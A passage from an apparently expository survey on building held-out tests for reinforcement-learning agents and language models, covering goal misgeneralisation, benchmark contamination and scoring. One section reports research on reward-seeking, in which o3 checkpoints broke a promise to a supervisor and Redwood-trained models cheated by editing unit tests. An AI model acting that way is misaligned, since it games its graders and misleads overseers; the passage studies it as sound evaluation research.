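| three_thirds | 0.692 (6) | 0.369 (10) |
| MSRL | 0.670 (7) | 0.529 (2) |
| Baseline | 0.370 (11) | 0.200 (11) |

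The changes in rank suggest that learning quickly and generalising from a few levels are partly separate abilities. This evidence is weak because teams could submit different code to each track.

The submitted code trained on 200 levels of each secret game before the organisers tested it on that game. A good score therefore means that a learning method works on a game its designers had not tuned it for, but not that a trained agent can play a game it has never encountered. The secret games made up only a fifth of the final average.

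To play a new game zero-shot, an agent needs some way to find out what the game rewards. XLand, DeepMind's system for generating three-dimensional worlds and the rules of the games played in them, gives the agent its goal as an input. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, build each goal from simple statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which its goal is satisfied. A few shapes, colours and relations are enough to produce more than $10^{18}$ possible goals.

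Stooke and colleagues built two kinds of held-out test. The larger came from the generator and contained 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each played with seven different sets of co-players, for 11,746 tasks. They sampled equal numbers of competitive, cooperative and mixed games, since purely random sampling could have missed the rarer kinds. When they generated the validation set, they removed every world and game within a certain distance of the test set. This is stricter than using new seeds, because a new seed can produce a game that differs from an old one by a single word.

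The other test used 42 hand-written tasks, partly because a failure on a generated task can be hard to interpret. The generator was also very unlikely to produce many of the hand-written tasks. In one, the agent must get a player who follows it around to step on a red floor. In another, a ball starts at the top of a slope, and the agent must keep it off the red floor at the bottom without holding it. Others were versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent had trained on about 700,000 games, none of which was capture the flag.

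The XLand agent scored some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. However, an episode lasts 900 steps and satisfying the goal for one step is enough to count, so an agent moving at random would presumably succeed in some games. The controls, physics, objects and goal vocabulary are also the same in training and testing, so XLand mainly tests new combinations of known parts.

### Robot policies in unfamiliar scenes

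Robotics researchers can similarly hold out objects, furniture and instructions. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) uses one such model, OpenVLA, to compare reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations. The simulated task was to pick up an object from a table and put it in a receptacle.

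Training used 16 tables and 16 objects, in varying positions. The 15 shifted test environments use nine other objects, 16 receptacles, five tables and 16 distracting textures, all held out from training, along with other changes. Five environments change what the camera sees, seven change the objects, receptacles or instructions, and three change positions, including one where the object moves during the attempt.

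The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, about the number at which more demonstrations stopped helping. The reinforcement-learning policy learned by trial and error with PPO. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) reports success rates in the shifted environments of about 75% after reinforcement learning and 55% after imitation.

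Reinforcement learning succeeded about 94% of the time in distribution and 75% after the shift, while imitation fell from about 78% to 55%. The two methods were therefore already 16 points apart before any shift. Reinforcement learning kept 80% of its in-distribution success rate and imitation kept 71%. Reinforcement learning was still more robust, but its advantage is a good deal smaller than it appears from the shifted rates alone.

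Poyarkov and colleagues then ran the experiment again. These are their success rates, in per cent:

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 82 | 92 |
| New appearance | 74 | 76 |
| New objects, receptacles or instructions | 60 | 75 |
| New positions or movement | 46 | 82 |
| Average of the 15 shifted environments | 62 | 77 |

The overall difference is 15 points, but the difference is almost zero on new appearances and 36 points on new positions. The overall figure also depends on how many environments of each type the designers happened to build. If the three types counted equally, it would be about 18 points.

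Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the large difference on positions. An agent that learns by trial and error often misses its grasp during training, and so learns to recover. The planner's demonstrations contain no missed grasps, and the imitation policy tended to continue after a miss as if the grasp had succeeded.

The imitation baseline also improved from 55% to 62% in the rerun, although it used 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and an eighth of the training steps. The original comparison therefore probably understated what imitation can do. Poyarkov and colleagues also combined the two methods by penalising the reinforcement-learning policy for departing from the imitation policy early in training, and it reached the same 77% in half as many steps.

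Reinforcement learning may not bring such gains everywhere. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes training a different robot model, π0.5, by imitation on simulated tasks and then with PPO, using rewards for success on the training instructions and scenes. On two types of altered test, Swap and Task, the ordinary version of the model stayed within 4 points of its pre-PPO score in every case. Reinforcement learning may have helped OpenVLA more because its training included so many tables, objects and positions, but the models and tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

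### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues ran a test similar to the one with the cheese. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random reachable positions. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often skipping the coin.

This is goal misgeneralisation again: the agent earns low reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues make "appears to pursue" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's recorded path $\tau$:

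$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta(R)$. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is following some arbitrary policy $d$ with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

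An experiment in a small grid world compared two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it doesn't. Each explanation was scored by the negative log-probability it gave the behaviour, where lower values mean a better fit. For an agent that always walked to where the goal used to be, the values were 14.1 with a goal and 30 without, so the goal explanation fits far better. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, they were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the explanation without a goal. Nobody can compute these values in larger environments, so experimenters instead guess what goal the agent might have learned in place of the intended one, build levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and score the agent on each goal separately.

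In CoinRun, an episode with a moved coin can end with the agent collecting the coin, reaching the end of the level without it, or dying or getting stuck. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 60 of 100 levels. In the other 40, the first agent reaches the end without the coin 38 times and dies twice, while the second reaches the end twice and dies 38 times. Both earn the same reward, but the first seems to have the wrong goal, while the second is bad at getting through the levels.

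Some of the 60 coins may also be accidental, because a randomly placed coin is often on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which might pass for partial success. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Suppose the standard agent goes for the coin in a share $s$ of levels, always gets it there, and otherwise picks it up at the baseline rate $b$. Its overall rate is then $c = s + (1-s)b$, which gives

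$$s = \frac{c-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.5913-0.5550}{1-0.5550} \approx 0.08.$$

So an agent that goes for the coin in about 8% of levels would be expected to score 59%. The true share may be even lower, since the paper suggests that the difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues obtained their own baseline by counting how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. A builder can also reduce the problem by putting coins only where an agent running to the end would miss them.

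Several stand-ins for the intended goal may fit the same behaviour. For example, a CoinRun agent that always goes to the end of the level could be running right or heading for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines.

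An agent can learn a stand-in for the intended goal even when the two don't match perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewards opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

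Small changes to the training levels can alter the result considerably. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, goal misgeneralisation became much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In mazes, by contrast, agents relied on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. Anyone building such a test therefore needs to check how many training levels already separate the goal from the stand-in.

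### When the stand-in is the grader

Training language models by reinforcement learning creates a similar ambiguity. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the model's answers and usually rewards what the developers want. The model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards the right behaviour, the two tendencies are as hard to tell apart as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level.

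Their way of moving the coin is to change what the model believes. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and papers about a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of answers with a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, the measure is

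$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents must describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials, they gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing, so a shift towards comprehensions could have been an attempt to please any of them. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so that the model has no behaviour to copy. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a capable model may recognise this as a test and act accordingly.

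Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless coding-style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

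They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished by any means. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

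| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the late model trained on any of these documents, its rate was close to 87%. The large difference therefore comes mostly from how honest the model became once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

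To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, which the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), attributes to that model's weak training. They also tested two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. After this training, the average grader gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

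Comparing the gap across stages of training is more reliable than measuring it at one stage. If the documents about the grader happened to be more persuasive than the ones about leadership, that would distort the gap at every stage but would not easily explain why it grew. Still, the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways, which the experimenters did not check broadly. A result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the experimenters had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably.

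In CoinRun, adding levels with moved coins helps because an agent that runs to the right loses reward on them. Adding more varied tasks may not, by itself, remove a model's habit of predicting its grader, because a model that predicts correctly loses no reward on any graded task.

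## Building held-out tests for language models

The training text of a commercial language model can run to tens of trillions of tokens and is usually secret. People outside the developer can't reserve part of it for testing, as researchers do with mazes, or look up whether it contained a given question. Instead, they write or find material that is unlikely to be in the training text, then look for signs that it was there anyway.

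### A twin for an old test

The most direct method is to write a new version of an existing test and compare scores on the two. OpenAI's GSM8K, released in 2021, has about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By mid-2024, the best models were scoring over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching test, GSM1k, to find out how much contamination had inflated such scores.

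The team matched the new test's difficulty to GSM8K's in several steps. Human writers, working without language models, each saw three GSM8K problems with an estimated *N* steps and wrote a new problem with *N* steps. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. This and a quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

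Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k seems no harder. Two models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets, but models that old may solve too few problems for this comparison to mean much.

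Models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, the benchmark it was written to match. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked test items only partly explain the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.36), which suggests some memorisation. But one of the models with the largest drops gave that text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model's synthetic training data may have included GSM8K's chains of reasoning but not its problems. Other developers may have collected similar problems, or released whichever version of their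 model did best on GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that the gaps do not separate contamination from other causes.

GSM1k is of little use for testing today's best models, which have almost no room left to improve on such problems, but it is still of some use for small ones. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with the 4-billion-parameter version scoring 82.6% on GSM1k and 86.1% on GSM8K. These gaps may be too small, because Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Once a test is public, newer models can train on it, which can shrink the gap without any improvement in generalisation.

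### Templates with new names and numbers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. A faster method is to turn an old problem into a template, with blanks for the names and numbers, and fill in the blanks at random. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems this way and called the result GSM-Symbolic. They tested 25 models, found lower scores on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

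Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. A basic problem is that there are only 100 originals. A model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 questions, so a drop of a few points might be noise. The 50 variants of one problem are also not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds the original hard will probably find them all hard. Długosz and colleagues handled this with a model of the form

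$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a_i + b\,v + c\,\gamma.$$

Here $a_i$ is the baseline for template $i$, $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. A negative $b$ means that variants are harder than their originals after allowing for the size of the numbers.

Without the last term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed half of the remaining significant effects. The original study's conclusion that language models in general can't reason was therefore premature. A better template would draw its numbers from the same range as the original test.

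Even a perfect template makes a narrow test, because every variant needs the same steps in the same order. Passing shows that a model has not simply memorised the answer, but a model that has memorised the steps will also pass.

### Changed rules

A counterfactual task changes a rule that a model would normally assume. For example, the tester might ask for sums in base eight, or for legal chess moves when rooks move diagonally. A model that has only memorised the usual procedure will get these wrong. The results are hard to interpret, however, because an unusual rule also makes a task harder for someone who understands it, as with long division in base eight.

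This problem affects a recent test of coding agents. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks that its creators wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of these tasks, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports reruns of both versions with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original version and 62.5% on the altered one, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops could mean that the models had become too specialised in the original tasks, or that the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model known not to have seen the original tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but there may be no such model that codes well enough.

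The type of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the drop in its score. Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated requirements that appear only in the hidden grading scripts of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When researchers edited a task to contradict such a requirement, the model kept following the old one. If the edit had only made the task harder, that would not explain why the model's mistakes matched the hidden script.

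### New combinations of known skills

A tester can also combine familiar skills in a new way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, standard ways for a program to store information. In the simplest case, a single-skill task starts with the list [1, 2, 3], and the model must insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, the model might then have to delete the item at position 0 from the new list and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

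In one experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, trained only on single-skill tasks and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. Single-skill training often improved single-skill scores but did little for composed tasks. Composed training improved composed scores and generally kept or improved single-skill scores. The difference was greatest when a problem branched into parts whose results had to be merged later. On these problems, all the models were nearly perfect at the separate skills, but the single-skill model's score on the whole problem soon fell to almost zero as length increased.

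A bound explains why good scores on separate skills guarantee so little. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on single steps drawn from the single-skill training distribution $q$. For a composed task with $T$ steps, take the probability of facing situation $c$ at each step, given no earlier mistake, and add up these $T$ probabilities to get $m(c)$. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\epsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{m(c)}{q(c)}.$$

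If composed tasks present the same situations as single-skill training, in the same proportions, then $C = T$. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the chance of failure is at most 20%. But suppose one situation makes up 0.1% of single-skill training and 1% of every step of a composed task. Then $C$ is at least $20 \times 0.01 / 0.001 = 200$, and the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The model may still do well on composed tasks, but its single-skill score is no longer a reason to expect that.

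He and colleagues also changed the structure of the test problems. One composed task was to build a binary search tree, which stores smaller values to the left of each node and larger values to the right. They varied the order of the inputs to make the trees more lopsided or more balanced than in training. Another composed task was to build a graph by connecting any two numbers that differ by more than 30. At test time they changed this threshold to 10, for a denser graph, or 50, for a sparser one. The trained model beat the starting model in every case, though by a smaller margin on lopsided trees and sparse graphs.

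The model improved much less on tasks that needed skills absent from its training. Some of these tasks extended the trees and graphs to two dimensions. Others hid the same structures in a story about booking clinic appointments or travelling between planets. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks brought much larger gains, so the model could learn them but had not picked up the necessary skills from the simpler tasks.

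As with the property companies, these results apply only to what Qwen3 learned from the extra training, since it had probably already been trained on a lot of code that inserts and deletes list items.

### Recent, invented and unpublished material

Dated tests use material from after the model's training data ends, such as last month's programming contest, to avoid testing the model on questions it trained on. The model may still have seen a question if the contest organisers reused an older one, or if the developer continued post-training after the announced pretraining cutoff, as developers often do. Each test is useful only for models with earlier cutoffs, so someone has to keep collecting new questions.

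Invented languages give the tester more control. A tester could design a small programming language, describe its rules in the prompt and use an interpreter to check the model's programs. The keywords can be nonsense words, so that memorised code is of little direct use. But if the language is just Python with different keywords, a model can translate from Python without learning much. A model may also fail on a language very unlike existing ones just because it lost track of a long list of rules. Rare existing languages are less artificial, but they may still have a manual and several thousand programs online.

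An invented format also becomes familiar once people publish examples. The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles on coloured grids, with numbers standing for the colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that the format was familiar to the model, but does not show that it had seen the official test puzzles, which are private. According to the same report, models can overfit even to private puzzles if the public ones are too similar.

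The other option is to use unpublished text. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from code licensed from companies. In an earlier test, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of tasks from public projects and 14.9% from private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Private code may simply be harder to work with, so the difference does not measure contamination. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

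### One problem in four versions

These methods are most informative when used together. Suppose this problem has been online for years: "Mia packs 4 boxes with 6 candles each and gives away 5 candles. How many are left?"

| Version | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 24 − 5 = 19 |
| Renumbered | 7 boxes of 8 candles, 9 given away | 56 − 9 = 47 |
| Changed rule | Original numbers, but all numbers are in base eight | 23 |
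| New combination | Mia lights one remaining candle each day, starting on Monday. On which day does she light the last? | Friday |

In base eight, 23 means two eights and three ones, which is 19 in base ten. For the new combination, the model must work out that 19 candles are left and then count 18 days forward from Monday.

A model's passes and failures could form several patterns:

| Original | Renumbered | Changed rule | New combination | What the pattern suggests |
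|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | It remembers this problem, or can handle only small numbers |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It knows the usual procedure but cannot adapt or extend it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | It can combine skills but has trouble with the unusual rule |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | It can adapt the procedure but has trouble with the extra step |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | It has a fairly general skill, or trained on all four kinds of problem |
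| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | It made a slip, or the published answer is wrong |

The wrong answers help to identify why the model failed. An answer of 19 to the renumbered problem suggests that the model recalled a memorised answer, while 46 looks like an arithmetic error. An answer of 19 to the base-eight problem suggests that the model ignored the new rule.

The tester also needs to test the added skills separately, by asking the model to write 19 in base eight and to name the day 18 days after a Monday. Suppose that, over several hundred such problems, a model gets 90% of the base-eight questions and 80% of the weekday questions right. If its errors are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty, it should get about 72% of the combined problems right. A score of 40% would suggest that the model has trouble combining the skills, but a score of 70% would not.

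### Checking that a test is unseen

**Text overlap search** looks for test questions in the training data. GPT-3's developers, for instance, looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both. This method requires access to the training data, and it misses reworded questions. For example, it would not match "Mia fills four boxes with six candles each and gives away five" to "After filling four boxes with half a dozen candles apiece, Mia parts with five", because the two share no long sequence of words.

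Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such a search misses. They searched all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They used embeddings to find the training items closest to each test question, then had a language model judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one item that met this test, which they called a "semantic duplicate", for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together caught 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

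Verbatim copies of test questions can also get into training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The model's developers had reported scores on this benchmark and have since corrected the problem.

**Completion tests** need only the model. The tester gives it part of a test item and checks whether it can supply the rest. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reconstructed missing parts much less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because the given part made the missing part easy to guess.

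A model that recites material absent from its prompt is much harder to explain away. Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the text and solution of a SWE-bench Verified coding task from its ID alone. OpenAI explains why it stopped using that benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment in which four base models (models before post-training) kept writing after answering a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce other questions from the same test, with their answers. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a typo.

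The same source recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last among the four models. This is too harsh an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. However, finding no recitation is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems. ERNIE recited only 6% of HumanEval+, which has largely the same problems as HumanEval, presumably because its reference solutions differ and only exact matches counted.

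**Probability tests** look for weaker traces of memory. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes one that compares the probability a model gives to a test file in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled copies. If the order of the questions is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random shuffles. The test can detect training on the file, but not training on the questions individually or in different words. Braun also tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activations, but the method failed even on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. A negative result from such methods is therefore poor evidence that a model was not trained on the test.

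**Comparing scores before and after a cutoff date** does not require finding traces of contamination. If a model solves 70% of contest problems from before its training cutoff and 55% of later ones, it may have trained on the earlier problems. But the later problems may also be harder or cover new topics. Braun points to a similar flaw in tests that try to distinguish training text from newer text. On several of these, a classifier can do well without consulting the model, using only differences in topic and style.

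A second model with a later training cutoff can help separate contamination from a change in difficulty. Suppose the first model's data ends in January and the second's in July, and both are tested on problems from before January and problems from between January and July. If the first model's score falls from 70% to 55% and the second's from 72% to 67%, the newer problems seem to be about 5 points harder. The other 10 points of the first model's drop might be due to contamination, though the second model may also have learned useful facts from the newer data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check that uses several benchmarks to look for inflated scores after one of them is released.

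**Comparison with a matched new set**, as with GSM1k, controls for difficulty better than dates do. It also measures score inflation directly, which is useful because exposure to a benchmark does not always raise a model's score on it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on clean data mixed with three copies each of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on clean data alone. However, its score on one of the six, a set of mathematics contest problems, did not change.

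A matched set cannot detect training that helps equally with the old and new questions. Spiesberger and colleagues showed this with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy was 66.0% before training. After training on one type of rewrite, it was 85.8% on the half with rewritten versions and 86.2% on the other half. Using the second half as a matched new set would have shown no gap, even though training modelled on the test had added about 20 points.

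A smaller amount of rewritten test data also raised scores. When four rewrites of each problem in half the benchmark made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after clean training. The effect depends on the benchmark, and rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles either made little difference or lowered the score.

The leading models did equally well on GSM1k and GSM8K, perhaps because they were good at arithmetic in general, or perhaps because they had trained on thousands of problems like those in GSM8K. GSM1k cannot distinguish these explanations because its designers made it as similar to GSM8K as they could, so for a model trained on such problems it is a new in-distribution test.

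Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control benchmark that tests a related skill in a different form. If training raises the target score but not the control score, the model has probably learned something specific to the target. For MuSR, they used a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, and the fine-tuned models showed no significant improvement on it. But Olmo 3 started at only 28%, and guessing scores about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. For MBPP, they used HumanEval. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on rewritten MBPP problems, so the model had learned something useful beyond MBPP.

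## Turning held-out results into a score

Suppose the maze agent finds the cheese in 95% of its training mazes, 90% of new mazes from the same program and 75% of larger mazes. Someone who wants to use the agent in large mazes mainly needs the 75%, while someone improving the training method may care more about the 20-point drop from its training score. Researchers have a formula for each purpose, and the formulas can rank the same agents differently.

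| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | $J_{\text{train}} - J_q$ | How much does the agent lose outside its training levels? |
| Normalised score | $(x-f)/(c-f)$ | How far has it got from a floor towards a ceiling? |
| Share above a threshold | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[s_m > \tau]$ | On how many tasks is it good enough? |
| Worst-tenth score | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}$ | How does it do on the tasks where it does worst? |
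| Effective robustness | $J_q - \beta(J_p)$ | Does it beat what its in-distribution score predicts? |

Here $x$ is a raw score, $f$ the floor and $c$ the ceiling. The agent's scores on $M$ tasks are $s_1, \dots, s_M$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The same scores sorted from lowest to highest are $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}$ and so on, and $k$ is a tenth of $M$, rounded up. The function $\beta$ predicts a score under distribution shift from an in-distribution score, using the results of other models.

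### Small gaps and high averages

The generalisation gap is the sum of two losses:

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_q = (J_{\text{train}} - J_p) + (J_p - J_q).$$

The maze agent loses 5 points on new mazes of the usual size and another 15 when the mazes get larger. Training on more mazes of the usual size might remove the first loss without affecting the second.

A weak agent can have a tiny gap. If another agent finds the cheese in 12% of training mazes and 11% of larger ones, its gap is only 1 point, even though it fails in most mazes of both kinds. Kirk and colleagues point out that even a random policy is likely to have a gap of 0. They recommend looking at the test score first, and using the gap to choose between agents with similar test scores or when a user needs assurance that performance will not fall far after deployment. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in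 deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes agents whose training methods generated new levels for them. These agents did well on levels like the generated ones but poorly on both the original training levels and the test levels, so the gap between their original training and test scores was small.

Normalising puts tasks with different units on one scale, but the result depends on the floor and ceiling. In the grid-world study *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), a random policy solved 14.1% of the test maps. With that as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, a 50% success rate becomes $(50 - 14.1)/(100 - 14.1) = 42\%$.

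A poor choice of scale can let one task dominate an average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found this problem in papers that divided each Procgen score by that of PPO, a standard algorithm. If PPO scores 0.02 on a game and a new method scores 0.20, the new method's normalised score is 10, which can outweigh several games on which it does worse than PPO. They recommend rescaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

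Even with a sensible scale, an average can hide failed tasks. Suppose agent A scores 0.70 on each of 20 tasks. Agent B also averages 0.70, but it scores 0.95 on fourteen tasks, 0.25 on two, 0.10 on two and 0 on two.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Share of tasks above 0.5 | 100% | 70% |
| Worst tenth | 0.70 | 0.00 |

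The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues favour it because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less than the median when there are only a few training runs. This makes it useful for comparing learning algorithms, but in a test of generalisation, the lowest quarter may contain the failures that the test was meant to find.

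The share also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would drop agent A from 100% to 0% but leave agent B at 70%. Experimenters should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results, or plot the share at every threshold, a plot Agarwal and colleagues call a performance profile.

The worst-tenth score tends to be too low when each task has few episodes. If agent A's scores are success rates and it plays each task only ten times, it will be unlucky on some tasks, and its worst two will average around 0.46 even though its true rate is 0.70 on every task. One remedy is to pick the worst tasks using half the episodes and score the agent on the other half.

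### Allowing for general ability

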